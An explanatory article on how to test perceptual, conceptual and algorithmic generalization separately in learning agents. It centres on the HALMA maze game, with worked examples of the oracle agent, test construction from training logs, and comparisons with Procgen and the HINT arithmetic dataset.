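# Perceptual, Conceptual and Algorithmic Generalization in Learning Agents, and How to Test Each Separately

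## Three kinds of generalization and why one test score cannot tell them apart

In machine learning, generalization is a trained system's ability to do well on cases that were absent from its training. For a system that acts, such as a program that plays a game or steers a robot, the word covers several abilities. The system has to recognize what is in front of it, work out how those things relate to one another, and choose what to do. *HALMA* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2021), a workshop paper from the University of California, Los Angeles, calls these abilities perceptual, conceptual and algorithmic generalization. It also introduces a maze game of the same name, short for Humanlike Abstraction Learning Meets Affordance, built to test all three together.

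In that game the agent never sees the maze, only a panel of coloured digits that stand for distances. Suppose the panel shows a red 3, meaning that there is a wall three squares to the left, and the agent tries to jump five squares left and is blocked. It may have mistaken the 3 for an 8 because the handwriting was unfamiliar. It may have read the 3 correctly but never learned that 3 is less than 5, so it couldn't tell that the jump was too long. Or it may have both skills but explore badly, trying one jump after another in any new maze to see which succeed. All three faults produce the same record of a failed move, a penalty and no change in position. They need different repairs, though, since a better image recognizer would not help an agent that cannot compare numbers.

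### Agents, policies and what counts as unseen

In this literature, an agent is a program that repeatedly receives information about its surroundings and picks an action. The agents in HALMA learn by reinforcement learning, in which the environment returns a number, called the reward, after each action. Reaching the goal of a maze earns a positive reward, and running into a wall earns a negative one. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually written $\pi(a|s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward.

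Often the agent cannot see the whole state. A chess program sees the entire board, whereas a HALMA agent sees a handful of digits and has to work out the maze from them. Researchers call such problems partially observable. The latest observation may not be enough to act on, so a good policy may need a memory of earlier ones. It may also need to use some moves to gather information, which is why exploration counts as a separate skill.

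Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that, for a long time, much reinforcement learning research trained an agent on an environment, such as an Atari game, and then scored it on exactly the same environment. The resulting policies often failed when the only change was to the random seed, the number from which a program generates a level. The remedy, borrowed from supervised learning, is to train the agent on one set of levels and test it on a separate set. "Zero-shot" means that the agent gets no extra training on the test levels before it is scored.

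To say precisely what is new about a test level, Kirk and colleagues use the contextual Markov decision process, an idea that Hallak and colleagues introduced in 2015. It describes a whole collection of levels as a single object:

$$\mathcal{M} = \big(S',\, A,\, O,\, R,\, T,\, C,\, \phi,\, p(s'|c),\, p(c)\big)$$

$C$, the set of contexts, matters most here. A context $c$ determines which level the agent faces, and can be a seed, an identification number or a list of settings. It can change only between episodes, where an episode is one run on one level. Within a level, $S'$ is the set of possible states, $A$ the set of actions and $O$ the set of observations. $R$ gives the reward, and $T$ gives the probability that an action leads from one state to another. The function $\phi$ maps a state and a context to what the agent observes. The probability of each starting state in a given context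 is $p(s'|c)$, and the probability of meeting that context is $p(c)$.

A tester then chooses a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts from $C$. A test context is unseen if it was not among the training contexts, but the tester also needs to know which part of the level it changes. If only $\phi$ changes, the agent faces the same maze drawn differently. If the starting states change, which for Kirk and colleagues covers the layout too, the agent faces a new maze. If $T$ changes, the physics changes. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), for example, contexts differ in properties such as gravity and friction, while the reward function stays fixed. If $R$ changes, the agent has a new objective. Kirk and colleagues sorted 55 environments in this way, and their entry for HALMA lists variation in observations and states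 but none in physics or reward.

The formula doesn't specify whether the agent can see the context, and studies differ on this. In *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the first state of an episode fully identifies the task. In HALMA, the context includes the maze layout, which the agent has to discover by moving around.

A new value is also different from a new combination of familiar values. Kirk and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated world with two settings, friction and gravity. In training, one setting varies between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 uses values that the agent has met, but never together, and they call this combinatorial interpolation. A test with friction at 1.1 and gravity at 1.5 requires extrapolation, because both values are outside the training range, and the agent's experience gives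 it much less guidance.

### The three levels

Xie and colleagues define perceptual generalization as the ability to represent perceptual signals an agent has not encountered before. The signal may be new in itself, like a 5 in a stranger's handwriting, or a new combination of familiar attributes. For example, an agent that has seen red 3s and green 5s should recognize a red 5 the first time it sees one.

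Conceptual generalization is how well an agent performs in unseen cases after limited exposure to the relational structure that underlies them. The project's web page, *Humanlike Abstraction Learning Meets Affordance in Rapid Problem-Solving*, gives the example of a teacher who tells a small child that 3 < 4, 4 < 5 and 3 < 5, then that 6 < 7 and 7 < 8, and asks how 6 compares with 8. "Less than" is not a visible property of either digit, so the child must have learned from the first group of facts that the relation is transitive.

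Algorithmic generalization is the ability to explore and plan well in problem configurations that the agent has never met. Some families of problems have a best way to gather information, and exploring well means discovering it and then using it on new problems in the family. Xie and colleagues use the example of a bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among several levers ("arms") with unknown payouts. In a version that Wang and colleagues designed in 2016, the payout of one arm reveals which of the others is best. An agent that has understood this family pulls the informative arm first and then goes straight to the best one, even though the best one differs from problem to problem. Planning well means putting together a long sequence of good moves in a new configuration once the agent has enough information.

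The boundary between perceptual and conceptual generalization is a little blurry. Xie and colleagues distinguish semantics, or what a thing is, from affordance, or what the agent can do with it. Their paper discusses affordance under perceptual generalization, using the example of toddlers who can tell a step they can walk down from a cliff. On the project page, however, the affordance tests measure conceptual generalization. Both placements can make sense, because seeing that a drop is walkable feels like perception, while judging that a jump of 2 + 3 squares exactly covers a distance of 5 takes arithmetic.

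The levels of generalization also don't correspond neatly to the symbols in the formula. A red 5 is a new combination of a familiar colour and a familiar digit, and the pair 6 and 8 is a new combination of two familiar digits. Both are combinatorial interpolation in the survey's terms, but the first requires recognition and the second requires inference. A tester therefore needs both the contextual Markov decision process, which describes how a test level differs from the training levels, and the three levels of generalization, which describe what the agent must be able to do about the difference.

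### Where the ideas came from

For perception, Xie and colleagues drew on David Marr, whose 1982 book *Vision* treats seeing as constructing descriptions from raw images. On this view, the output of vision is something like "a 5, red, at the upper left", and memory and reasoning work on that description instead of on the pixels. Marr is also famous for three levels at which one can explain a single system (what it computes, by what procedure, and in what hardware). These are easy to confuse with the three kinds of generalization here, but are unrelated to them.

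The conceptual level owes most to Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 essay *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. Its central idea is systematicity, which means that anyone who can understand some sentences can also understand certain others. For example, any native English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast this with learning a language from an enormous phrase book, where a person could learn any one entry without knowing the rest. They conclude that sentences and thoughts must be built from reusable parts, and argue from this that the mind cannot be, at the level of psychology, a connectionist network, meaning a web of simple units that excite and inhibit one another.

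Xie and colleagues study the same phenomenon without accepting the conclusion. Their agents are neural networks, and they test, among other things, whether such agents develop concepts that generalize as human knowledge does. But the phrase book illustrates their concern well. An agent could store "3 is less than 5" as an isolated entry, act on it perfectly throughout training, and have learned nothing about 6 and 8.

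Most researchers call this ability systematic or combinatorial generalization. Xie and colleagues say in a footnote that they prefer "conceptual" because it highlights the ability's function. I think the term also has another advantage, because the question about 6 and 8 requires an inference, and Fodor and Pylyshyn treat inference separately from systematicity.

The algorithmic level is modelled on what psychologists call cognitive control, the capacity to follow a goal or rule when habit favours a different response. A standard laboratory example is the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Botvinick and Cohen review computer models of this capacity in *The Computational and Neural Basis of Cognitive Control* (2014), one of two works on the subject that Xie and colleagues cite. Xie and colleagues draw a loose parallel, in which an agent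 with algorithmic generalization builds its strategy from concepts it already has and so can adapt the strategy to new problems.

### The trouble with random splits

Testers usually measure generalization with a random split. They generate many levels from one distribution, train the agent on some of them and score it on the rest. Xie and colleagues object that this treats generalization as purely statistical and ignores the internal structure of the problems. If the training mazes often show a red 3 beside a red 5, so will the test mazes, and an agent that has memorized digit pairs will already know most of the ones it needs. It can therefore score high without understanding "less than". A low score doesn't show which kind of generalization failed, because the test mazes differ from the training mazes in handwriting, digit pairs and layout all at once.

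Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games from OpenAI, shows the difficulty in another setting. Its standard protocol trains an agent on 200 levels of a game and then tests it on the full range of levels. A seed determines everything about a level, but testers can't tell from two seed numbers whether the levels differ in colour, layout or both. Kirk and colleagues conclude that measuring generalization along one particular factor in such an environment takes a great deal of work, either labelling the levels or taking the generator apart. They recommend environments that generate some of their content at random but let the researcher control the important factors.

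Subtracting the test score from the training score gives the generalization gap, which measures how much performance the agent loses on new levels, but not why. A small gap also does not mean that the agent performs well. Kirk and colleagues note that a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero, because it does equally badly everywhere.

Random splits are still useful because they catch agents that have merely memorized their training levels. Kirk and colleagues want some form of testing on held-out levels to become standard throughout reinforcement learning, and Xie and colleagues say only that the random split should not be the sole approach. *Inspecting Generalization of Reinforced Learners* (Ma, 2020), a master's thesis on HALMA by a co-author of the HALMA paper, shows more clearly how much random splits can miss. Some earlier navigation tasks used a single maze and varied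 only the start and the goal, so an agent could succeed by memorizing the maze. The Habitat challenge, in which agents navigate simulated buildings, tests agents in environments entirely new to them, and one agent came close to optimal performance there after large-scale training. Ma still classes that test with random splits, because Habitat has no explicit set of concepts from which a tester could deliberately hold some cases back.

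Several benchmarks test these abilities separately, but according to Xie and colleagues, they leave out how the levels interact. SCAN, in which a system translates simple commands into sequences of actions, tests new combinations of commands. But its symbols hardly vary, so, as Ma observes, it tests neither perceptual nor algorithmic generalization. The bandit problems test exploration but involve very few concepts. Xie and colleagues claim that conceptual generalization builds on perceptual generalization, because an agent must recognize two digits before it can compare them. Algorithmic generalization, they claim, builds on both, because good exploration and planning depend on getting such comparisons right.

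## The HALMA maze game and what a player must understand

HALMA is named after the board game Halma. In Super Halma, a fast variant, a pawn can leap over several others in a row, so players have to count before they jump. Xie and colleagues imagine teaching it to Ada, a preschool child who does not yet have a firm idea of numbers. Explaining the rules to her would be pointless, but she might gradually work out the arithmetic herself if an adult played with her, said whether each jump was legal and rewarded her for getting a pawn home. The computer game keeps this style of teaching and very little else of Halma. It has one pawn, no opponent, and a maze that the player never sees.

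### Reading the panel

The panel that stands in for the maze is a small picture scattered with handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of such images. Their size and position are random and mean nothing. Each digit gives a distance in squares, and its colour gives a direction: red for left, orange for up, yellow for right and green for down. Digits in four other colours give the distance and direction to the goal, so a white 2, for example, means that the goal is two squares further right.

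Walls and crossings share the same colours. When the panel has two red digits, the smaller is the distance to the nearest crossing (which can be a T-junction) on the left, and the larger is the distance to the wall. With a red 3 and a red 5, the player can turn off after three squares and can go no further than five. Nothing else on the panel distinguishes the two digits, so a player who doesn't know that 3 is less than 5 cannot tell where to stop.

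The panel does not show zeros. A player with a wall immediately to the right sees no yellow digit and must infer from its absence that the way is blocked. At a crossing, the panel also shows a shape that gives the correct direction. A square means left, a triangle means right, and the circle and pentagon mean up and down. The shape appears only if the player stops at the crossing, not if the player jumps over it.

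### Choosing a move

To move, the player picks a direction and then a distance. A basic action covers 0, 1, 2 or 3 squares. Xie and colleagues chose this small range to match the theory of core knowledge in developmental psychology, which holds that people grasp very small numbers early. To go further, the player combines several basic actions into a single move, called an option. In the game's hardest setting, an option can have up to five actions, all in the same direction. Someone who wants to go five squares left could choose 2 + 3, 2 + 1 + 2, or one of eleven other sums. Five slots holding numbers from 0 to 3 allow 1,024 sequences in each direction, but these produce only 16 different distances. An agent that has to learn each sequence separately therefore has far more to learn than one that can add.

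The player sees only the panel at the landing square, not the squares in between. If a wall is in the way, the pawn stays where it was and the player loses 5 points. Reaching the goal earns 100 points. A move also earns one point for each square it takes off the Manhattan distance to the goal (the number of horizontal squares plus the number of vertical squares), and loses one point for each square it adds.

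### Three structures built from the natural numbers

Xie and colleagues say a player has to learn two grammars and a causal structure that connects them. A grammar here is a set of rules that can produce many arrangements from a few parts, as the rules of English produce sentences from words.

The spatial grammar covers how panels are composed. A panel contains a variable number of digits, each with a value, a colour, a size and a position. Any two digits are related in many ways, such as which is larger on the page or further to the left, but the only relation that matters in the game is which of two digits for the same direction has the lower value.

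The temporal grammar covers how basic actions add up to options. It doesn't depend on the panel, since 2 + 3 and 2 + 1 + 2 both equal 5 in any maze. The causal structure connects panels to moves. For example, if the wall on the left is five squares away and the player moves two squares left, the red 5 on the panel changes to a red 3.

Xie and colleagues compare affordance to the precondition of an action in STRIPS, an AI planning language from 1971, and causality to the action's effect. A precondition must hold before the action is possible. In HALMA, a move is possible if it is no longer than the distance to the wall, and its effect is to reduce that distance by the length of the move.

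These structures give the player four kinds of numerical fact to work with:

| Kind of fact | Example | Use in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Order between two digits | 3 < 5 | Telling the crossing from the wall |
| Equality between a digit and an option | 5 = 2 + 1 + 2 = 2 + 3 | Jumping exactly as far as the digit allows |
| Order between a digit and an option | 1 + 2 < 5, but 5 < 2 + 2 + 3 | Telling a possible jump from an impossible one |
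| Equality across a move | 5 = 3 + a move of 2 | Predicting the next panel |

All four come from one mathematical object, which Xie and colleagues write as

$$\langle \mathbb{N},\ +/-,\ =,\ < \rangle$$

meaning the natural numbers with addition, subtraction, equality and order. They define addition from the successor function $s$, which takes each number to the next one. The rules are $n + 0 = n$ and $n + s(m) = s(n + m)$, so 3 + 2 is the successor of 3 + 1, which in turn is the successor of 3. Subtraction reverses this. If $m \leq n$, then $n - m$ is the number $p$ for which $n = m + p$.

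The condition $m \leq n$ also applies to jumps in the maze. A jump of five squares towards a wall three squares away fails, just as 3 − 5 has no answer among the natural numbers. A player who understood subtraction in this sense would know, without trying them, which moves were impossible.

However, the arithmetic applies only along the line of the move. Going two squares left brings the left wall two squares closer and leaves the right wall two squares further away, but the distances up and down depend on parts of the maze that the player may not have reached. The player also cannot use arithmetic to work out that red means left or that a triangle means right. These are conventions the player has to learn from experience before any of the numerical facts are useful.

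### Why the path comes before the maze

A common way to make a maze is to carve connected corridors at random and then choose a start and a goal. Xie and colleagues found that mazes made this way have places where even a player who reads the panel perfectly can go wrong. They wanted the simple strategy of making possible moves toward the goal to work in every maze.

They illustrate the difference with two corners, both at the bottom right of a maze. At the first, the panel shows a wall one square to the left and a wall three squares up, while the goal is four squares right and nine squares up. There is no yellow digit, so the player can't go right. Left leads away from the goal, so up is the only open direction that leads towards it, and up is correct. This corner belongs to an L-shaped path.

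The second corner is on a C-shaped path that goes past the goal and curls back. The walls are eight squares to the left and nine squares up, and the goal is three squares left and nine squares up. Both directions are open and lead towards the goal, but only going up reaches it, and the panel doesn't show which direction is right. A player who goes left has made no mistake in reading digits, comparing them or following the strategy, so counting the move as an error would wrongly attribute a flaw in the maze to the player.

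So the designers reverse the order. They first generate a path on which every step brings the player one square closer to the goal in Manhattan distance, and only then add dead ends. If the goal is above and to the right of the start, the path may go only up and right. For a rectangle $m$ squares wide and $n$ squares high, with the start and goal at opposite corners, the number of such paths is

$$\binom{m+n-2}{n-1}$$

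because the player takes $m + n - 2$ steps in all and $n - 1$ of them go up. Xie and colleagues count 738,980 possible paths with the start and goal inside a 10 × 10 grid. They describe valid paths as typically L-shaped, but the rule also allows staircases with many turns, as the worked example below shows.

A false branch may also lead towards the goal, so dead ends could bring the ambiguity back if there were no hint at each crossing. A player who stops at every crossing and follows the hint never enters a dead end, so in principle the designers can make the branches as complicated as they like. The dead ends have an average depth of 2 in the training mazes and 5 in the test mazes, so an agent that got through training by wandering into dead ends and back out will waste more moves doing so in the tests. Test mazes therefore differ from training mazes in the depth of their dead ends as well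 as in their digits and layouts.

The design makes mistakes easier to interpret, but it also makes the game easier than most real navigation. A player who follows the hints on a valid path never has to move away from the goal, so planning in HALMA doesn't involve detours.

### The oracle agent's first trial

An episode in HALMA consists of several trials in the same maze. Each trial ends when the player reaches the goal or uses up the moves allowed per trial, and the next begins back at the start. The player can therefore explore in the first trial and use what it has found in later ones.

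The oracle agent is a reference player that understands the whole task but, like any other player, sees only the panel. In the first trial it follows the hint at every crossing and heads towards the goal everywhere else. It uses the digits for the chosen direction to decide how far to go, and it never jumps past a crossing.

In Xie and colleagues' example, the goal is seven squares to the right of the start and two down. By the formula above, a valid path is one of 36 candidates. The table lists each move, the part of the panel that matters, and the levels of generalization the move would involve if its digits, digit pairs or layout were new to the player. A player might be able to solve a maze from training by memory alone.

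| Move | What the panel shows | Choice | Levels it draws on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Triangle; yellow 2 and yellow 5 | Right 2 | Perceptual (shape, digits and colour), conceptual (2 < 5), algorithmic (stopping for the next hint) |
| 2 | Triangle; yellow 1 and yellow 3 | Right 1 | Perceptual, conceptual (1 < 3), algorithmic (stopping again) |
| 3 | Triangle; yellow 1 and yellow 2 | Right 1 | Perceptual, conceptual (1 < 2), algorithmic (stopping again) |
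| 4 | Triangle; a single yellow 1 | Right 1 | Perceptual, conceptual (a move of 1 exactly covers a distance of 1) |
| 5 | No hint and no yellow digit; goal 2 down and 2 right; green 1 and a larger green digit | Down 1 | Perceptual, conceptual (comparing the green digits), algorithmic (working out the direction without a hint) |
| 6 | Triangle; a single yellow 2 | Right 2 | Perceptual, conceptual (a move of 2 exactly covers a distance of 2) |
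| 7 | Hint for down; goal 1 down; green 2 | Down 1 | Perceptual, conceptual (1 < 2, so the goal comes before the wall) |

Xie and colleagues call this a trial of eight moves, but their eighth frame only shows the pawn at the goal, so the agent chooses seven moves.

Over the first four moves, the yellow digit for the wall goes from 5 to 3 to 2 to 1 and then disappears. It falls each time by the length of the move, as the causal structure requires. A player who knew this could predict the wall's distance before seeing the next panel, but could not predict the next crossing.

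The fifth move is the hardest. There is no hint, because the pawn isn't at a crossing. The goal is equally far down and to the right, but the missing yellow digit means the way right is closed, so the agent has to go down. It could jump two squares and land level with the goal, but that would take it past a crossing one square down, where the hint points right. The oracle agent compares the two green digits, sees that the smaller one is 1, and stops at the crossing. A player that could read every digit and compare every pair might still fail at the algorithmic level, making the longer jump because it had never learned that hints are worth stopping for.

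In hindsight, the agent used more moves than necessary at the beginning. Every hint in the first corridor pointed right, so a single jump of five squares would have brought it to the same place. But it could not have known that in advance, and it needed the extra moves to explore without relying on luck, because in another maze the correct turning might have been at the first crossing.

### What merging saves in the second trial

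In the second trial the agent already knows where the first corridor leads, so it can replace the moves of 2, 1, 1 and 1 with a single move of 5. It can build that move as 3 + 2, 3 + 1 + 1, or any other sum that equals 5. This cuts the trial from seven moves to four: right 5, down 1, right 2, down 1. No other moves can merge, because an option cannot turn a corner.

Merging draws on both upper levels. Adding the distances is conceptual. If the agent has never made a jump of 5 before, it has to work out that the four distances it covered separately add up to one possible jump. Deciding to skip crossings where it stopped a few moves earlier is algorithmic. That decision also needs memory, because the starting panel gives the same distances in both trials and doesn't show that the agent has been there before. In the playable version of the game at *Humanlike Abstraction Learning Meets Affordance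 in Rapid Problem-Solving*, human players get some help with remembering because the screen keeps their last three panels and the moves they made in view.

The maximum length of an agent's options limits how much it can merge. Xie and colleagues ran the game with maximum lengths of one, three and five actions. When the maximum is one, no move can cover more than three squares, and the player hardly needs to understand how actions add up.

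Agents have a reason to merge, because later rewards count for less. During training they try to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \geq 0} \gamma^{k}\, r_k\right]$$

where $k$ is the number of moves the agent has already made in the episode, $r_k$ is the reward for its next move, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor of 0.95. The count does not start again with each new trial, so each extra move takes 5 per cent off the value of everything after it. In the example, the goal reward of 100 is worth about 74 when the agent reaches it on the seventh move of the first trial. The goal reward in the second trial is worth about 60 if the agent merges its moves and about 51 if it repeats all seven. The same discount discourages careful exploration, since every stop at a crossing in the first trial also lowers the value of the later ones.

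### The training mazes

Xie and colleagues train each agent on only 100 mazes to test whether it can learn the underlying relations from limited experience, as Ada would have to. Training lasts 2,000 episodes, an average of 20 for each maze. An episode has up to 10 trials, with at most 200 moves in a trial and 500 in the whole episode. An agent that keeps getting lost therefore runs out of moves halfway through its third trial, while one that finds the goal quickly gets all 10 trials and much more practice at merging.

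The designers also balanced the colours in the training mazes, so the four colours for walls and crossings appear about equally often, as do the four for the goal. Without this balance, an agent might do well by favouring a common direction instead of reading the panel. More than 90 per cent of panels have between three and six digits, and none has more than eight.

Xie and colleagues did not balance how often each digit appears. In a typical training set, the digit 1 appears over 4,000 times and the digit 9 fewer than 100 times, with a steep decline in between. Some of this imbalance follows from the game. A player who walks down a nine-square corridor one square at a time sees every digit from 9 to 1, while a player in a short corridor never sees a 9. The added branches also create more crossings, and so more short distances. They accept the imbalance as part of the game, and note that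 the frequencies of number words in human languages follow a similar pattern.

This makes mistakes with large digits harder to diagnose. An agent that sees a green 7 and a green 9 has had little practice at recognizing a 9, at comparing numbers that large, or at stopping for crossings in long corridors, so a jump past the crossing could be a failure at any of the three levels. A tester needs a record of what the agent saw in training to narrow down the cause, and Xie and colleagues use such a record to choose the test mazes.

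## Building tests from what the agent has already experienced

A tester who controls everything a learner sees doesn't need to keep a record of it. If the training material is a fixed list of questions and answers, the tester can remove whatever should be new in the test, and the learner's actions can't reintroduce it. HINT (Handwritten arithmetic with Integers) uses a fixed list of this kind. *A Minimalist Dataset for Systematic Generalization of Perception, Syntax, and Semantics* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes the dataset and grew out of an earlier version, *A HINT from Arithmetic* (2021). Three of the authors also worked on HALMA.

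### Withholding items from a fixed list

A HINT question is a picture of a handwritten sum such as (3 + 2) × 8, and the model has to answer 40. During training, the model is given only the final answer, not which symbol is which or that the addition comes first, so it has to work out three things. Perception is recognizing the symbols. Syntax is how they combine into an expression, including what parentheses do. Semantics is what each symbol contributes to the calculation, for example that × multiplies. (HALMA uses "semantics" differently, for what a coloured digit stands for.) HINT's syntax and semantics both belong to conceptual generalization. HINT has no algorithmic level, because the model answers once and has nothing to explore.

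The training expressions have at most 10 operators and values of at most 100. Anything beyond those limits is new by construction, and the designers use this to make five test subsets:

| Subset | Expressions | Length | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Seen in training | Within the training range | Within the training range |
| SS | New | Within the training range | Within the training range |
| LS | New | Longer | Within the training range |
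| SL | New | Within the training range | Larger |
| LL | New | Longer | Larger |

All five subsets use new handwriting. Nothing else is new in subset I, so a model that fails there has failed at perception. Only the length changes between SS and LS, so a drop in accuracy from SS to LS suggests trouble with syntax. A drop from SS to SL suggests trouble with semantics.

Even here the separation isn't perfect, because a longer expression gives the model more symbols to misread. If the model reads 99 per cent of symbols correctly and its mistakes are independent, it will read every symbol in a 20-symbol expression correctly about 82 per cent of the time, but only about 67 per cent of the time with 40 symbols. Accuracy would fall on the longer expressions even if its grasp of syntax were perfect. Li and colleagues also ran the test with the correct symbols in place of the images, so they can check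 for this.

The best network that Li and colleagues tested on images got a little over half of the answers right, averaged over the subsets. They also tested GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, and found a considerable gap between machines and people. Scaling up didn't look practical, because on the trend they measured, 90 per cent accuracy would require a model with $10^{33}$ parameters and $10^{15}$ training examples. *Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine for Systematic Generalization* (2022) then presented a system with separate parts for perception, parsing and calculation, which improved on the earlier results mainly by handling longer expressions and larger values better. These results come from models several generations old, so they are little guide to what a model could do in late 2026. The test design is still useful, because a tester can work out from the limits on length and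 value exactly what a model trained on the HINT list has not met in that list.

### Why withholding fails when the agent can move

HINT's designers could delete every 3 from the training list and keep every 4, but HALMA's designers can't because, as Xie and colleagues point out, an agent that sees a red 4 can move one square left and see a red 3. To hide the red 3, the designers would also have to hide every larger red digit.

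This would limit the yellow digits as well as the red ones. If no square in any maze has a wall three or more squares to its left, then no horizontal corridor is more than three squares long, so an agent standing at the left end of one can never see a yellow digit above 2. Withholding one digit in one colour would therefore remove most of the numbers from half the game.

The designers also could not blank out the red 3, because a missing red digit already means that the path to the left is blocked.

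Withholding a pair of digits is less drastic but has the same problem. Suppose the designers want to save the red pair 3 and 5 for the test, where a crossing is three squares to the left and a wall is five. An agent that sees a red 4 and a red 6 can take one step left and see 3 and 5. The pair 5 and 7 leads to 4 and 6 in the same way, so the designers would also have to withhold every pair in this sequence, from 4 and 6 up to 7 and 9.

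Whether an agent sees 3 and 5 depends on how it plays. From 4 and 6, a cautious agent takes one step and sees 3 and 5, while a bolder one jumps four squares to the crossing and never sees them. Two agents can therefore train on the same 100 mazes and have different experiences, so Xie and colleagues choose the test after training, once they know what the agent has seen.

They compare this to a teacher watching a student. If the student keeps making decisions that require knowing that an orange 3 is less than an orange 5, the teacher can ask about 3 and 5 in another colour. If the student has seen a red 4 turn into a red 2 after moving two squares left, the teacher can ask whether 2 or 4 is smaller.

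### From experience to test mazes

The procedure has four steps.

1. **Store the experience.** For every move in training, the tester saves the panel before it, the move itself and the panel after it. Xie and colleagues call this store the agent's external memory, although it belongs to the tester and the agent cannot consult it.

2. **Turn the moves into digit pairs.** The tester sorts the pairs into knowledge bases, each a record of relations that the agent presumably understands. If two digits of the same colour appear on one panel, the pair goes into the semantics base. If a digit changes from one non-zero value to another during a move, the two values go into the base for affordance and causality. If a digit disappears because the agent has covered the whole distance, the tester assumes that the agent now knows what that digit allows. Two digits used up in this way also make a pair.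 Only the four colours for walls and crossings count.

3. **Choose pairs that are new but inferable.** The tester looks for pairs that are missing from the agent's record in some respect, but that it could work out from what the record does contain.

4. **Build a maze around each pair.** The smaller digit becomes the distance to a crossing and the larger one the distance to a wall. The tester joins such segments into a path and adds dead ends.

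The third step produces three families of tests. In the rules for these tests, $S$ is the semantics base, $A$ is the base for affordance and causality, and $p_x$ is a pair of digits $p$ in colour $x$.

- The semantic test, which probes perceptual generalization, uses $p_x$ if $p_x \notin S$ but $p_y \in S$ for some other colour $y$. It also has a version that puts a familiar pair on a panel with unfamiliar companions.
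- The affordance test, which probes conceptual generalization, uses $p$ if $p_y \notin S$ for every colour $y$, but $p_y \in A$ for at least one. The agent has never seen the two digits side by side, but has seen one turn into the other, or has used up both.
- The analogy test, also conceptual, uses a pair that qualifies for neither of the other tests but follows by transitivity from two pairs that do. The tester also requires a complete example of such an inference elsewhere among those pairs, so that the agent has had something to learn the pattern from.

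### A log of five moves

Here is an invented log for a very inexperienced agent. It shows only the wall digit from one panel to the next, leaving out the digits for other directions and the goal. We assume each move occurred often enough to count.

| Move | Panel before | Action | Panel after | Added to semantics base | Added to affordance and causality base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orange 3 and orange 5 | Up 3 | Orange 2 | Orange 3, 5 | Orange 2, 5 |
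| 2 | Red 4 | Left 2 | Red 2 | – | Red 2, 4 |
| 3 | Yellow 5 | Right 1 | Yellow 4 | – | Yellow 4, 5 |
| 4 | Green 7 | Down 1 | Green 6 | – | Green 6, 7 |
| 5 | Orange 8 | Up 1 | Orange 7 | – | Orange 7, 8 |

The first move puts a pair in each base. The agent saw an orange 3 and an orange 5 together, and the distance to the wall then fell from 5 to 2. No move in this log ends at a wall, so no digit is used up.

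For the semantic test, the tester can use 3 and 5 in red, yellow or green, because the agent has seen these two digits side by side only in orange. For the affordance test, the tester can use any of five pairs: 2 and 5, 2 and 4, 4 and 5, 6 and 7, or 7 and 8. The agent has never seen any of these pairs on one panel, but in each case it has watched the larger digit turn into the smaller one.

The only candidate pair for the analogy test is 6 and 8. The log contains 6 < 7 and 7 < 8 but no direct comparison of 6 and 8. It also contains 2 < 4, 4 < 5 and 2 < 5, which together form a complete example of the pattern.

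To build a semantic test from the green pair, the tester makes a corridor with a crossing three squares down and a wall five squares down. An agent that can transfer its knowledge from orange to green will move down three squares and read the hint. If an agent jumps to the wall instead, it will miss the hint and may have to find its way out of a dead end.

The digits from 1 to 9 make 36 pairs, and this log supports tests on only seven of them. The agent cannot learn from the log how 1 compares with 9, for instance, so a wrong move on that pair would not show that the agent had failed to generalize from its experience.

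### Is a valid move evidence of understanding?

The procedure depends on the knowledge bases roughly matching what the agent knows. To build them, Xie and colleagues assume that the agent made its valid moves because it understood the relevant inequalities, and that it understands the equalities in the moves it has experienced. For example, if a move of two squares turned a red 4 into a red 2, they assume the agent understands that 4 = 2 + 2.

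I think the first assumption is much too generous. On the first move in the log, the agent moved up three squares and stopped exactly at the crossing, as an agent that understood 3 < 5 would. But moving up one, two, four or five squares would also have been valid, because the wall was five squares away and the environment lets agents jump past a crossing.

An agent could even make valid moves without reading the numbers. Moving one square is valid whenever the panel shows a digit in the right colour, whatever the digit is, so an agent that had learned only what the colours mean, and always moved one square, would never hit a wall. It would also see many digit pairs along the way, and the tester would credit it with understanding them all.

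Xie and colleagues recognize part of this problem. Because some valid moves come from random exploration, they count a pair only after a minimum number of visits. That filters out a lucky move that happened once or twice, but not a habit like moving one square at a time, which would easily pass any threshold. Raising the threshold also removes pairs that the agent has met a few times from the record, so the tester may treat a pair as new when the agent could remember it.

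The second assumption has a similar weakness, because an agent can see a 4 become a 2 without working out why. An agent without memory never sees both panels at once when it chooses a move. Its training may still connect them, because the learning algorithm adjusts the policy based on what happened after each move, but the log alone can't show whether the agent learned arithmetic from that connection.

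Some evidence suggests that the agents' valid moves did not reflect a general understanding. The simplest agent in the HALMA experiments had no memory and received the correct labels in place of images. About 95 per cent of its moves were valid in the training mazes, but only 63 per cent were valid in new mazes from a random split. If most of its valid moves in training had come from comparing distances correctly, the drop should have been much smaller.

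Giving an agent too much credit can make the tester blame the wrong level. Suppose the record lists an agent as understanding the orange pair 3 and 5, and the agent then fails on the green pair. The tester will conclude that it couldn't cope with a new colour. But if it never understood the orange pair either, the problem is conceptual and the new colour didn't cause it. To find out, the tester could first put the orange pair in a new maze and check that the agent stops at the crossing there. Only agents that passed would go on to the green pair.

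### Different tests for different agents

Everyone who takes HINT answers the same questions. In HALMA, the questions depend on the agent's own log, so two agents may get the same score on different tests. One may have faced a new pair such as 1 and 2, and the other a pair such as 7 and 9, whose digits it had hardly seen. Even two training runs of the same agent can produce different tests. Xie and colleagues trained each agent from five random seeds and reported the best result.

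They do make the scores more comparable by measuring each agent against the oracle agent in the same maze. This corrects for some mazes needing more moves than others, but not for some digit pairs being harder. A fairer comparison would use only pairs that were new to every agent, though this would leave fewer pairs to choose from.

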